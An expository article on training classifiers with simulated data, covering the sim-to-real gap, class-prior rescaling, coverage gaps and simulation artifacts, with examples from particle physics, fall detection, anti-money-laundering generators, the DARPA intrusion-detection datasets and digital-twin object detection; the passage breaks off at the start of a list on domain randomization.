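# Classifiers trained on simulated data: the gap to real data, and what to do when the real distribution is only partly observed

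## What a classifier trained on a simulator learns

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as falls and ordinary movements, fraudulent and legitimate payments, or different kinds of particle collision. Most classifiers learn from labelled examples, and in many fields those examples are artificial. They may come from physics code, volunteers acting out an event, hand-written rules or a prompted language model. In the broad sense, a simulator is any process that produces artificial labelled examples.

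People use simulators because real labelled cases are rare, expensive, dangerous to collect or inaccessible. Money laundering data has several of these problems. Banks do not publish their transactions, each bank sees only its own customers' side of a transfer, and most laundering escapes detection, so an unknown number of the labels in real records are wrong. *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (Altman, Blanuša and colleagues, 2023) argues that artificial transactions can be better than real ones for comparing detectors. The paper's simulator tags illicit funds at their origin and follows them through every transfer, so the labels are complete.

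The detectors at the Large Hadron Collider record jets, narrow sprays of particles. Particle physicists want to know which jets contain a particle with a bottom quark, but they cannot look up the right answer. *Transforming jet flavour tagging at ATLAS* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2025) describes a classifier, GN2, that learned to identify these jets from simulated collisions. Each of its networks trained on roughly 260 million simulated jets, with labels taken from the simulation's record of the particles inside each jet.

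Fall detection relies on staged falls because researchers cannot ask frail people to fall. In *SisFall*, Sucerquia, López and Vargas-Bonilla (2017) fixed motion sensors to the waists of 23 adults aged 19 to 30, who acted out 15 kinds of fall onto landing mats. The older volunteers performed only everyday movements, on a physician's advice, except for one 60-year-old judo expert who also acted out falls.

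A hand-written generator puts expert knowledge into explicit rules. *AMLNet* (Huda, Foo and colleagues, 2025) presents a generator for money laundering that includes rules for "structuring", which means splitting a sum so that each part stays below the amount that banks must report. The simplest of these rules splits the sum into nearly equal parts of less than $9,500 each.

A language model can generate simulated text. Self-Instruct, a method for making training data, expands 175 human-written instructions into 52,000 generated examples. A developer building a filter for dangerous requests can similarly prompt a model to write thousands of dangerous requests and thousands of harmless ones.

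### Source, target and gap

A classifier is trained on cases from the source distribution and used on cases from the target distribution. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between its performance on simulated data and on real data.

Some papers, such as *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore, 2025), give the same name, or nearly the same, to the distance between the two distributions. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) calls the difference between environments the "reality gap" and the difference between results the "performance gap". The distinction is useful because neither gap determines the size of the other. A simulator can be wrong about many things that are irrelevant to the label, and according to the same survey, replicating the real world exactly is neither achievable nor necessary. A simulator can also be nearly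 right overall but wrong about the one feature the classifier depends on. Simulated data tend to be cleaner than real data, with less noise and fewer rare events, according to *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026), and the discrepancy carries over to any model trained on them. A short derivation shows why.

### The simulator's posterior

Suppose engineers want to detect cracked bearings in water pumps. The input x is a ten-second vibration recording, and the label y is 1 for a cracked bearing and 0 for a sound one. Cracks are rare, so the engineers write a simulator. It draws a label with probability p_sim(y), then draws a recording from p_sim(x|y), the distribution of recordings for pumps in that condition. The classifier estimates the probability of a crack as a number f(x) between 0 and 1.

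Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which charges −log f(x) for each cracked pump and −log(1 − f(x)) for each sound one. On average over the simulator's output, the recordings at one particular x contribute

−a log f(x) − b log(1 − f(x)), with a = p_sim(x|1) p_sim(1) and b = p_sim(x|0) p_sim(0).

Setting the derivative with respect to f(x) to zero gives a/f(x) = b/(1 − f(x)), and therefore f(x) = a/(a + b). By Bayes' rule this is the posterior probability of a crack, given the recording, in a world where the simulator is exactly right. In general form:

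p_sim(y|x) ∝ p_sim(x|y) · p_sim(y)

*An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (Dax, Heimel and Louppe, 2026) follows the same steps for two samples of equal weight. The result holds only in the limit where the network is flexible enough to reach the best value at every x and there are enough data to determine that value. Cross-entropy is not essential, since Richard and Lippmann proved in 1991 that the result also holds for squared error, as *Introducing Conceptual Geological Information into Bayesian Tomographic Imaging* (2022) notes.

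The derivation does not involve real pumps. More simulated data and a larger network bring f(x) closer to p_sim(y|x). If the real posterior is different, they also make the classifier reproduce the simulator's errors more exactly.

For some purposes, the user wants a classifier that faithfully reproduces the simulator. *Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers* (2015) shows how a classifier can stand in for a simulator's likelihood ratio when nobody can compute the likelihood directly. Problems arise when someone treats the output, which describes the simulator, as a description of the real world.

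Written as odds, the formula keeps its two ingredients apart:

f(x)/(1 − f(x)) = [p_sim(x|1)/p_sim(x|0)] × [p_sim(1)/p_sim(0)]

The first bracket describes how cracked and uncracked pumps sound in the simulator. The second is the class mix, which the engineers chose, so *Discriminative versus Generative Approaches to Simulation-based Inference* (2025) writes it as an explicit factor. If a recording is 50 times more probable from a cracked simulated pump than from an uncracked one, and half of the simulated pumps have cracks, the classifier's output is 50/51, or 98%. But if one real pump in 1,000 has a crack, and the simulator is otherwise perfect, the correct probability for the same recording is just under 5%.

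In AMLNet, both brackets contain assumptions. The rule about parts under $9,500 is part of p_sim(x|y), so a detector trained on the data learns laundering as the simulator's rules define it, which leaves out launderers who work differently. The class mix is part of p_sim(y). About 0.16% of the generated transactions are laundering, whereas Huda and colleagues cite a rate of one in 21,000 for some banks. For such a bank, the training odds are about 33 times too high.

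An error in the second factor is easier to repair than one in the first, provided the true class frequencies are known. *MaxiMask and MaxiTrack* (2019), which presents a classifier of contaminated pixels in astronomical images, uses Bayes' rule to rescale the classifier's outputs from the priors implicit in training to other priors. If every pixel carried the same weight in training, those implicit priors would be the class proportions of the training set. Because the weights differ, the method estimates the priors from the classifier's average output on a test set with the same composition. This correction does not work for the first factor. Engineers can tune a simulator's parameters, but tuning cannot fix a misspecified simulator, which O'Callaghan and colleagues define as one that cannot reproduce the real distribution at any parameter setting. Physicists often add nuisance parameters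 to absorb modelling errors, but Dax and colleagues warn that such parameters cannot describe some errors and that others would require too many of them.

### Ways in which source and target differ

The pump detector can go wrong in several ways, and each has its own term.

| Term | Meaning | In the pump detector |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Different inputs occur; the relation of label to input stays the same | Real pumps mostly run fast and simulated ones slow, but a given recording is as likely to mean a crack in either |
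| Label shift | The classes occur at different rates; each class looks the same | Half of the simulated pumps have cracks, against one real pump in 1,000 |
| Change in the relation of label to input | The same input now calls for a different label | A new lubricant gives sound pumps the rattle that used to mean a crack |
| Coverage | The extent to which simulated data reach the kinds of input that occur in the target | The simulator puts cracks in the outer ring of the bearing and never in the inner ring |
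| Density ratio | How much more probable an input is under the target than under the source | A kind of recording that is three times as common in the plant as in the simulation has a ratio of 3 |

Covariate shift and label shift rarely hold at once. If cracked and intact pumps keep their characteristic sounds while cracks become rarer, a given rattle is less likely to mean a crack. The relation of label to input has then changed, which covariate shift rules out. A developer who assumes one of the two shifts is therefore making a claim about the plant, and that claim determines the correction. Label shift calls for the rescaling described above. Under covariate shift, the ideal classifier needs no correction wherever the simulator supplies data, though a classifier of limited capacity may have used that capacity to fit slow pumps.

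A bound on the density ratio limits how much a covariate shift can hurt a classifier. A classifier's excess error is its error minus that of the best possible classifier. If the relation of label to input is the same in both distributions and the density ratio never exceeds C, the excess error on real data is at most C times the excess error on simulated data. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, derive guarantees of this kind for finite samples, and a weaker version for ratios that are only rarely large.

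All of this depends on the simulator covering the real inputs. Where the simulator never produces an input x, both a and b in the derivation are zero, so the loss contains no term for that x and f(x) can take any value. The density ratio is then infinite. Odunlami and colleagues split the target into a covered and an uncovered part, and they concede that in realistic settings one can hardly verify that the uncovered part is empty. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026), a study of pose estimation on a sim-to-real benchmark, describes sim-to-real problems as lacking sufficient overlap between the domains.

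Gaps in coverage can be deliberate. In SisFall's preliminary survey, older people who lived independently named stairs as a common place to fall, but the researchers left stair falls out because acting them was too dangerous. Developers can also add data to widen coverage. The ATLAS physicists added simulated decays of a hypothetical heavy particle to their training data because those decays produce jets at energies that their main sample, of top quark pairs, hardly reaches.

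### Measuring performance

Sensitivity is the share of positives that a classifier flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of negatives that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive. All three depend on the threshold, the score above which the classifier flags a case. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative, so 0.5 corresponds to chance and 1 to perfect ranking.

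Suppose the pump detector catches 90% of cracked pumps and wrongly flags 1% of uncracked ones. On a simulated test set of 100,000 recordings, half of them from cracked pumps, it raises 45,000 correct alarms and 500 false ones, for a precision of 99%. In a plant where one recording in 1,000 comes from a cracked pump, 100,000 recordings yield 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones, for a precision of 8%. Precision falls because it depends on the proportion of recordings that come from cracked pumps, while sensitivity, false-positive rate and AUROC stay the same because they depend only on the distribution of recordings within each class.

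The same calculation can be done for AMLNet, where Huda and colleagues report a precision of 0.84 and a sensitivity of 0.97 on test data from their own generator. If laundering is as common in the test data as in the whole dataset, the false-positive rate is about 0.03%. With that rate and the same sensitivity, precision would be about 13% at a bank where one transaction in 21,000 is laundering, assuming that real launderers and customers behave exactly as the generator's rules prescribe.

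A headline accuracy can also be calculated in a way that ignores the class mix. SisFall's best figure of 96% is the mean of sensitivity and specificity (one minus the false-positive rate), so it doesn't show how many false alarms a wearer would get for each real fall. AUROC has a related weakness for rare events because it averages over all thresholds, including many that would produce an intolerable number of false alarms.

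### Three views of the remedy

Developers usually know something about the target, but not everything. A target is partly observed when only some of its inputs, labels, classes or summary facts are available. For example, a plant may have years of unlabelled recordings, labelled recordings from healthy pumps only, or just an estimate of how often bearings crack. There is disagreement about what to do in such cases.

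One view is that the simulator should be made accurate or varied enough that real data fall within the range the classifier saw in training. Supporters can point to object detectors, described in *World Models* (2026), that were trained only on simulated images with randomly varied settings and then worked on real scenes. A second view is that the classifier should be adapted to unlabelled real data, which are often plentiful where labels are scarce and show directly where the simulator is wrong. O'Callaghan and colleagues take this approach when they fit an explicit model of the simulator's error to unlabelled observations. A third view treats simulation as a starting point and holds that labelled real cases must determine what the classifier finally learns, or at least how far it should be trusted. ATLAS practice comes close to this. *A continuous calibration of the ATLAS flavour-tagging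 classifiers via optimal transportation maps* (2025) describes how physicists measure tagging rates in recorded collisions, divide them by the simulated rates and use the result to correct the simulation.

The three views are compatible in a single project, and large experiments combine them, but they differ on three points. The first is how to handle inputs that the simulator never produced. Someone who trusts simulation expects a classifier trained on enough variety to handle them, while methods that reweight simulated cases by the density ratio have no such cases to reweight. The second is whether a good score on held-out simulated data, or on data from a second simulator, is evidence about the real world or only about the first simulator. The third is whether, when the target is only partly observed, unlabelled inputs or a known fault rate can justify correcting the classifier, or whether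 a correction requires a labelled representative sample, drawn from the target at random or with known probabilities.

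## How a simulator's assumptions reach the classifier

Errors in a simulator commonly affect the classifier in five ways. Classes may occur at the wrong rates, the examples of a class may look unrealistic, whole kinds of input may be missing, the data may lack the noise of real measurements, or a by-product of the simulation may identify one class. Network intrusion detection, the automatic search for attacks in network traffic, has had nearly all of these problems. Real traffic contains private data, and even experts struggle to say which of it is malicious. Most public datasets therefore come from laboratory networks, according to *Network Intrusion Datasets*, a survey of 89 of them (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025).

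### Class frequencies

When cracked pumps go from half of the recordings to one in 1,000, the pump detector's precision falls from 98.9% to 8.3%, and its scores overstate the probability of a crack. If it was trained on equal numbers of cracked and sound pumps, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that the pump is cracked. At the plant's rate of cracks, the same recording gives odds of only 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. An operator who wants an alarm only when a crack is more likely than not would need a threshold of 0.999 instead of 0.5.

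The balanced mix is often deliberate. Goldschmidt and Chudá recommend it for training, because the usual training methods assume classes of similar size, but they want test data to have the real mix. The balance becomes misleading when it carries over into the test set or when someone reads the scores as probabilities. Even datasets of live traffic can be unrealistically balanced. One from a 2009 cyber defence competition, in which real people attacked and defended a network, contains nearly as much malicious traffic as normal traffic (Garcia Cordero, Vasilomanolakis and colleagues, 2018, *On generating network traffic datasets with synthetic attacks for intrusion detection*). A detector tested on that dataset would look far more precise than it would be on an office network.

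This matters even when the true mix is not extreme. Goldschmidt and Chudá describe a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless traffic. With 100 harmless cases for every attack, about half of its alarms are false. If only the simulator's class proportions are wrong, rescaling the classifier's scores corrects them, and unlabelled real data can sometimes supply the true proportions.

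### The appearance of a class

Rescaling doesn't correct for a class that looks different in the simulator from how it looks in real data. Particle physicists can study this problem conveniently because they have more than one simulator for the same process. Two widely used programs, Pythia and Herwig, simulate how a few energetic quarks and gluons turn into jets. Nobody can calculate this process entirely from first principles, and the two programs approximate it differently. Herwig orders the emission of new particles by angle and Pythia by transverse momentum, which gives different patterns of particles far from the centre of the jet.

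*Reweighting and Analysing Event Generator Systematics by Neural Networks on High-Level Features* (Furuichi, Lim and Nojiri, 2025) compares the two programs on a standard task, distinguishing jets that come from top quarks from ordinary jets, which mostly come from gluons. A third program generated the initial collisions for both, and the same detector simulation processed the results, so any difference between the jets comes from the step that the two programs simulate in between.

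The two programs agree well on average. Top jets have a mean of 35.7 constituents in Pythia and 35.9 in Herwig, and ordinary jets have 43.4 and 41.9. They disagree more about jets with unusually many constituents. At 70 constituents, top jets are 1.25 times as common in Herwig as in Pythia, while ordinary jets are only 0.62 times as common. A classifier learns the ratio between the two classes, which here differs between the programs by a factor of 1.25/0.62, or about 2. If the only information about a jet were that it had 70 constituents, an ideal classifier trained on Herwig would therefore give odds of a top quark about twice as high as one trained on Pythia, and at most one of them can be right about real jets. Physicists had tuned both programs to measurements, but a simulator can match an average and still be wrong in the tail, and classification often depends on the tail.

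Furuichi and colleagues then took a neural network trained on Pythia jets and set its threshold to keep half of the top jets. It misclassified one in 90.5 ordinary jets as top jets on Pythia data and one in 71.7 on Herwig data. The false-positive rate thus rose by about a quarter, from 1.1% to 1.4%.

Top jets and ordinary jets seem to be harder to tell apart in Herwig's simulation than in Pythia's, so that rise may not come from training on the wrong simulator. When the same group trained and tested the network on Herwig jets, it let through one ordinary jet in 62.6, which is worse still. An ideal classifier trained on Herwig would do at least as well on Herwig jets as any other, so the gap between the two rates probably also reflects imperfect training or differences between the two tests. The AUROC was also lower for training and testing on Herwig, at 0.929, than for training and testing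 on Pythia, at 0.944. The choice of simulator here mostly affects the performance that a physicist would expect on real collisions, which is one reason why ATLAS physicists measure their tagging rates in recorded data.

### Missing kinds of input

Pythia and Herwig at least produce the same kinds of jet, but many simulators leave out some kinds of input altogether. A classifier with a fixed list of classes usually gives them probabilities that must add up to one, so it can't report that an input belongs to none of them. For example, a classifier of network traffic will assign a new kind of attack to one of its existing classes, using boundaries it learned for separating other kinds of traffic. It may well label the attack harmless and give that label a high probability.

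Soltani, Ousat and colleagues (2021) argue in *An Adaptable Deep Learning-Based Intrusion Detection System to Zero-Day Attacks* that this makes a learned detector vulnerable in the same way as the older detectors that search for the signatures of known attacks. A zero-day attack is one that defenders have not met before. In an analysis that Soltani and colleagues cite, 11 of 18 such attacks were previously unknown. Goldschmidt and Chudá cite an estimate that public datasets also omit many known attacks, covering only 33% of the known types. If so, nobody can learn from these datasets how a detector would handle most known types, though it wouldn't necessarily miss two thirds of incidents, because the covered types may be the most common ones.

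Simulated data can also lack harmless inputs, which leads to false alarms. Soltani and colleagues give the example of a university's registration period, when traffic looks abnormal but is harmless. A laboratory network that simulates ordinary working weeks doesn't produce such traffic.

If a simulator never produces some kinds of real input, a test set from the same simulator cannot reveal the gap, because it lacks those inputs too. Wrong class frequencies are different, because a developer can at least compare them with a known rate.

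### Missing noise

Simulated data can include every kind of input and still be too clean. To study how a gene evolved, for example, researchers arrange its sequences from different species in a table called a multiple sequence alignment. Each row is a species, and each column holds letters descended from a single ancestral letter. Evolution inserts and deletes letters, which shifts the rest of the sequence. Real genes come with no record of these changes, so a program has to infer the alignment, and it makes mistakes. A simulator records every insertion and deletion, so its alignments are exact.

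*Statistical framework to determine indel-length distribution*, which uses simulations to choose between models of insertion and deletion, warns that this difference can lead to wrong classifications. A letter in the wrong column looks like a mutation, and a classifier trained on data without alignment errors will count it as one, because that inference was correct in the simulated data.

One remedy is to give the simulated data the same kinds of errors as real data. *Detecting Interspecific Positive Selection Using Convolutional Neural Networks* presents OmegaAI, a classifier that looks for genes in which natural selection has favoured change. It is trained on simulated sequences aligned by an ordinary alignment program, rather than on the true alignments that the simulator produces. Realigning many simulations takes a lot of computing. Realigning all of them was impractical for the indel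 framework, which instead realigns 500 for each dataset, trains a model to predict how alignment errors distort the summary statistics, and applies the predicted distortion to the rest.

Both methods assume that an alignment program makes similar errors on simulated and real sequences. This is difficult to check because the reference alignments for real sequences are also uncertain. Serok, Polonsky and colleagues (2026) note in *A deep learning–based score to evaluate multiple sequence alignments* that the usual references are inferred from protein structure, and that different structural methods can disagree.

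Computer networks also routinely send packets twice, lose them and send them again, or deliver them with incorrect checksums, the numbers that let a receiver detect damaged data. Garcia Cordero and colleagues call the absence of such faults "unrealistic cleanness" and treat it as a sign of artificial traffic. A detector that learns what is normal from clean data and flags everything else may raise an alarm at each ordinary fault in a real network.

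### Artifacts that mark one class

Missing noise usually affects all classes alike. An artifact does the most damage when it affects only one class, because the classifier can then use it as a shortcut for predicting the label. This problem is well documented in the intrusion detection datasets that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory produced in 1998 and 1999.

The laboratory was comparing intrusion detectors for DARPA, the US military's research agency, which had paid for their development. To compare them fairly, it needed traffic in which it knew where every attack was, so it built a test network whose normal traffic was supposed to resemble the traffic between a military base and the internet. According to Garcia Cordero and colleagues, custom software imitated hundreds of users running UNIX applications. The 1998 data contained seven weeks of traffic with labelled attacks and two weeks without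 labels.

For 1999 the laboratory added Windows NT machines and more types of attack. *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, describes three weeks of training data and two weeks of test data, with more than 200 instances of 58 types of attack. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *1999 DARPA Intrusion Detection Evaluation Dataset*, the first and third training weeks contained no attacks, so that anomaly detectors could learn normal traffic and then flag departures from it. Eight sites took part, and Lippmann and colleagues reported low false alarm rates of fewer than 10 a day. *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations*, by Haines, Rossey and Lippmann, describes both the background traffic and the attacks as realistic.

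In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), McHugh objected that the evaluators had published little about how they validated the test data, and that questionable methods might have biased the results. According to a later account of the dispute (KDnuggets, 2007), his most important point was that nobody had ever shown that the data looked like real traffic. Even a brief inspection, according to the same account, showed data rates far below those of a real medium-sized network. McHugh could show that the claim of realism lacked support, but a dataset can be good enough without having been validated.

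In *An analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory evaluation data*, Mahoney and Chan (2003) made the comparison that McHugh had found missing, between the simulated traffic and real traffic from a university department's server. They found signs of artifacts in the simulated traffic, including one in the time-to-live field, a number in every packet that prevents lost packets from circulating forever. The sender sets the starting value, each router on the way subtracts one, and a router that brings it down to zero discards the packet. KDnuggets reports that all malicious packets in the data had a value of 126 or 253, while almost all benign packets had 127 or 254. If the senders started from 128 and 255, which are common choices, the attack packets had passed through two routers and the benign packets through one. The difference would then come from where the attacking machines sat in the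 test network, not from the attacks themselves.

An anomaly detector could exploit this without any information about attacks. After training on attack-free weeks in which 127 and 254 appeared repeatedly, it would correctly raise an alarm when a 126 appeared in the test weeks. It would also raise few false alarms, because the simulated traffic contained only nine different time-to-live values, as Garcia Cordero and colleagues note. Real traffic comes from many kinds of machine at many distances, so unfamiliar values would appear regularly. Mahoney and Chan concluded that such artifacts could give a detector an artificially low false alarm rate, which casts doubt on the encouraging figure of fewer than 10 false alarms a day.

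The size of the effect is less clear. If the KDnuggets account is right, the time-to-live field would reveal practically every attack, but Garcia Cordero and colleagues report that Mahoney and Chan used it to detect 33 of more than 200. The lower figure fits better with Mahoney and Chan's own summary, where they claim only that artifacts could help to detect "some novel intrusions". Their main experiment is stronger evidence. They ran five anomaly detection algorithms on the simulated traffic and again on a mixture of simulated and real traffic. With real traffic mixed in, an odd time-to-live value is no longer novel, so a detector has to find something else. The algorithms detected fewer attacks in the mixture, but for more plausible reasons.

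An artifact of the simulation can make a classifier miss real attacks, as well as inflate its test score. Suppose a classifier trains on equal numbers of simulated attacks and harmless sessions, and 99% of the attacks carry a mark that only 1% of the harmless sessions carry. Real attacks never carry the mark. If a real attack's content is five times as probable for an attack as for a harmless session, the classifier would give it a score of 5/6, or 83%, on the content alone. But the classifier has also learned to treat a missing mark as evidence that a session is harmless. If mark and content are independent within each class, the missing mark multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.01/0.99, and the score drops to about 5%.

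### Intrusion datasets since 1999

According to KDnuggets, the DARPA data stayed in use long after these critiques because nothing better was available. For a competition in 1999, researchers turned the 1998 DARPA traffic into KDD 99, a table of about seven million labelled connections. Garcia Cordero and colleagues note that more than 75% of its records were duplicates and that typical classifiers could label it with implausibly high accuracy. A revised version, NSL-KDD, removed the duplicates and included a larger share of records that were hard to classify. This made the benchmark harder, but selecting records from a simulation cannot make the simulation more like a real network.

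Later datasets have the same general problem, though the faults vary. In one set of synthetic port scans, in which an attacker probes a machine for open entry points, the generator left the same delay between all reply packets, so a classifier could recognize the scans by their regular timing. Goldschmidt and Chudá describe further faults in newer data. Some simulated attacks meant to overwhelm a server would fail to do so, or would succeed only in an unrealistic configuration. Bugs in feature-extraction software have produced missing values and duplicated entries. Audits by Liu and colleagues and by Flood and colleagues found wrong labels in several popular benchmarks.

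The usual way of labelling traffic can itself introduce artifacts. Dataset creators commonly label traffic by the time of the attack and the addresses of the attacker and victim. A classifier given times or addresses can then learn the labelling rule and score well without learning anything about attacks.

Such a shortcut is also harder to notice now than it was in 2003. Soltani and colleagues tested their detector on CIC-IDS2017 and its 2018 successor, which they considered among the most complex and up-to-date datasets available. Their network takes 200 bytes from each of 100 packets, or 20,000 numbers, and learns its own features. Mahoney and Chan could inspect the fields of a packet header by eye, but nobody can do that with 20,000 inputs. None of the faults that Goldschmidt and Chudá list repeats the time-to-live fault, but a high score on a laboratory dataset is still weak evidence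 until someone knows which features produced it.

Garcia Cordero and colleagues tried to remove the cause with ID2T, a tool that inserts synthetic attacks into a user's recording of background traffic. The tool measures properties of the recording, such as its time-to-live values and packet rates, and gives the attacks the same properties. This works for attacks that leave the network's behaviour unchanged, such as scans, but the tool's developers acknowledge that it only approximates the effect of attacks that change how the whole network behaves, such as floods of traffic. It also matches only the properties that somebody thought to measure. The same limit applies to synthetic text, in which certain words can mark one class.

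### Telling simulated data from real data

A developer who doesn't know which properties to check can train a second classifier to tell simulated cases from real ones, which requires no labels for the original task. If this classifier does better than chance, the features it relies on show where the simulator is wrong. Otherwise, it has found no difference.

Trost, Haag and colleagues (2023), in *Simulations of Sequence Evolution*, applied this test to the simulators used in much of evolutionary genetics. They collected 7,637 real DNA alignments and 6,971 real protein alignments. For each real DNA alignment, they estimated the evolutionary tree and the model settings that fitted it best, then simulated a new alignment from those estimates. The protein simulations also followed trees from real data. They repeated this with increasingly complex models of evolution, producing 15 simulated collections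 in all. They then trained two kinds of classifier to tell simulated alignments from real ones. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of real alignments and the share of simulated alignments classified correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.

The convolutional network scored between 0.93 and 0.9996, depending on the collection. Boosted decision trees using 23 hand-picked summary features scored at least 0.98 on every protein collection and as low as 0.77 on the others. More complex models of evolution tended to produce alignments that were harder to tell from real ones, but the network still distinguished them reliably, even though its protein version had only 4,831 parameters and examined only the mix of letters in single columns. The decision trees helped to identify a flaw in the simulations, which commonly scatter mutations evenly along a gene, whereas real mutations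 cluster.

These numbers do not measure how much the differences harm a classifier. Real proteins typically begin with the amino acid methionine, which the simulations do not account for. Trost and colleagues removed the first two columns of the real protein alignments so that the network could not use this difference. If those columns had stayed, the network could have distinguished real from simulated alignments very well by reading one letter. But a column that is the same in every species gives almost no information about which species are closely related, so a classifier that estimates evolutionary trees could ignore it without losing accuracy. In general, a difference between simulated and real inputs is harmless if it has no bearing on the label and the classifier does not use it.

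The second condition matters because a perfect score on the test means that simulated and real inputs do not overlap. Every real input then lies outside the task classifier's training distribution, and whether the difference affects its output depends on how it generalises. For sequence alignments, Trost and colleagues cite some separate evidence of a practical effect, from two earlier studies in which methods for building evolutionary trees met different conditions, or performed differently, on simulated and real data.

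If the second classifier can't tell simulated recordings from real ones, that proves even less, because the test ignores the labels. Suppose half of all pump recordings contain a rattle and half contain a hum, both in the simulator and in the plant, and the recordings are otherwise identically distributed. In the simulator the rattle indicates a crack, but in the plant the hum does. The second classifier can do no better than chance, yet a crack detector that has learned the simulator's rule is wrong about every pump in the plant.

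Rare classes create a more realistic version of the problem. Suppose a simulator reproduces intact pumps perfectly and gets the right rate of cracks, one in 1,000, but gives cracked pumps a sound that no real one makes. The best possible second classifier can tell real from simulated only for the one recording in 1,000 that comes from a cracked pump, and has to guess on the other 999. Its accuracy is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.5, or 50.05%. No test of ordinary size could distinguish that from chance, yet a crack detector trained on this simulator might miss every real crack.

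A low score can also reflect a weak second classifier. Trost and colleagues obtained their lowest score, 0.77, with decision trees on simulated DNA alignments onto which they had copied the gaps of real ones. Their network scored at least 0.93 on every collection. A team that had built only the decision trees would have thought those simulations much more realistic than the network's score indicates.

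The test is more informative when developers run it on each class separately and then check whether the differences affect the task. Furuichi and colleagues did both for Pythia and Herwig. For each class of jet, they trained a classifier to tell the two programs apart and used its output to reweight the Herwig jets to resemble Pythia's. They then compared the top-quark classifier's scores on the two sets. Before reweighting, the score distributions had similar shapes but differed noticeably among the jets that the classifier got wrong. Reweighting removed the difference for ordinary jets. For top jets that look like ordinary ones, a discrepancy of about 10% remained with the better of two reweighting methods and about 20% with the other. They could test each class separately because both programs label their jets. The same check on real data requires real cases whose class is already known.

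## The case for a better and more varied simulator

Many of the faults in the intrusion datasets were easy to fix once someone noticed them, and the ATLAS physicists filled a gap in their training data by simulating another kind of decay. Supporters of better simulation expect such fixes to work in general. They also point out that simulation can provide exact labels and as many rare cases as anyone wants, both of which are seldom available in real data.

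X-rays taken during surgery show the advantage of exact labels. *Rapid patient-specific neural networks for intraoperative X-ray to volume registration* reports that hospitals often don't save these images, and that the saved ones almost never come with the position of the X-ray machine's arm. A network needs that position to learn how an image lines up with an earlier 3D scan. The paper's software instead computes artificial X-rays from the patient's own scan. It sets the arm position for each image, so the label is exact.

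Breast cancer screening shows how a simulator can supply rare cases. *Impact of synthetic data on training a deep learning model* describes simulating lesions in mammograms of lesion-free breasts. A detector trained without any real cases still found a relatively high number of malignant lesions. Adding simulated cases to small sets of real ones raised sensitivity but lowered precision.

*CAI4CAI*, a 2019 overview of AI in surgery, warned that models trained on naive simulations would fail on clinical images. It recommended more realistic physical models where real images are too scarce for other remedies.

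There are two strategies for improving a simulator. One is realism, matching p_sim(x|y) to the real distribution. The other is variety, making the simulated cases so diverse that real inputs fall somewhere among them, even if some of those cases resemble nothing real. A realistic pump simulator would copy one plant's pumps, floor and microphones, while a varied one would draw all of these at random. Realism takes skilled work, and the simulator goes out of date when the plant buys new pumps. Variety takes little work, but the classifier learns an answer averaged over many plants that don't exist.

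### Realism and the faults that matter

Making a simulator realistic takes a lot of work, so it helps to know which details are worth the effort. Sudhakar, Hanzelka and colleagues (2023) measured this for object detection in *Exploring the Sim2Real Gap using Digital Twins*. They obtained 3D models of 20 household objects, such as a mug and a box of crackers, and bought real versions of 16 of them. They photographed each real object about 100 times on a table, with lamps at marked positions. Then they rebuilt the table, room and lighting in rendering software and produced 1,000 images per object. The rendered scene was a "digital twin" of the real one, so any remaining difference had to be small.

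The researchers then deliberately damaged the 3D models with faults that are common when software builds a model from photographs. These were holes or random bumps in the surface, blurred printed texture, and light and shadow carried over from a different room. In another version, they left the objects intact and dimmed the scene. They fine-tuned a detector on each version ten times and tested it on the photographs and on two existing sets of real images. The detector had already been trained on a large collection of real photographs, so the experiment did not test simulation alone.

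The table gives mean average precision, a score out of 100 that is higher when a detector finds more of the objects, labels them correctly and places accurate boxes around them.

| Rendered training images | Matching photographs | Single objects in varied real settings | Cluttered real scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean models | 81.9 | 67.2 | 37.8 |
| Light at 10% of its proper level | 81.1 | 66.4 | 38.2 |
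| Severe holes | 80.0 | 55.2 | 27.4 |
| Lighting from another room | 72.9 | 62.7 | 33.6 |
| Severely blurred textures | 71.0 | 44.9 | 28.0 |
| Severely bumpy surfaces | 65.7 | 20.3 | 18.9 |

With clean models, the detector came close to the 87.6 it reached after training on the real photographs. This is good evidence that realism helps, but it comes from the most favourable conditions possible, because the team could copy the target scene.

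Some faults mattered far more than others. Dimming the light to a tenth had little effect, perhaps because networks of this kind normalise brightness. Bumpy surfaces lowered the average score most on all three test sets, but the effect varied greatly between objects. On the matching photographs, the score for the pitcher fell from 90 to 5, while the score for the mustard bottle rose slightly.

Sudhakar and colleagues also asked artists how long each repair takes. Repairing holes takes 6.8 hours per model, and holes lower performance by only about two points on the matching photographs, so they recommend spending the time on bad lighting and on severe bumps and blur. But this ranking depends on the target: in varied real settings, severe holes lower performance by 12 points and bad lighting by only 4.5. A team whose real images looked more like those varied settings would therefore repair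 the wrong fault first if it took its priorities from the twin.

Even the clean models lost 15 points between the matching photographs and the varied settings, and another 29 in cluttered scenes. Part of this loss is unrelated to simulation, because any detector has more trouble with objects that hide one another. But training on a faithful copy of one room did not prepare the detector equally well for other rooms.

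### Domain randomization

A developer who can't copy the target can try to cover it. Domain randomization varies a simulator's settings so widely that the real world may look to the network like one more variation. The standard reference is Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, although Sadeghi and Levine had already used varied simulated scenes to train a controller for a real quadrotor. Tobin's group wanted a network to locate an object on a table from a single webcam image, accurately enough for a robot to pick it up. Their method has five steps:

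1. Choose parameters that change the image but not the right answer. The group chose surface textures, lights, camera position, irrelevant objects on the table and image noise.
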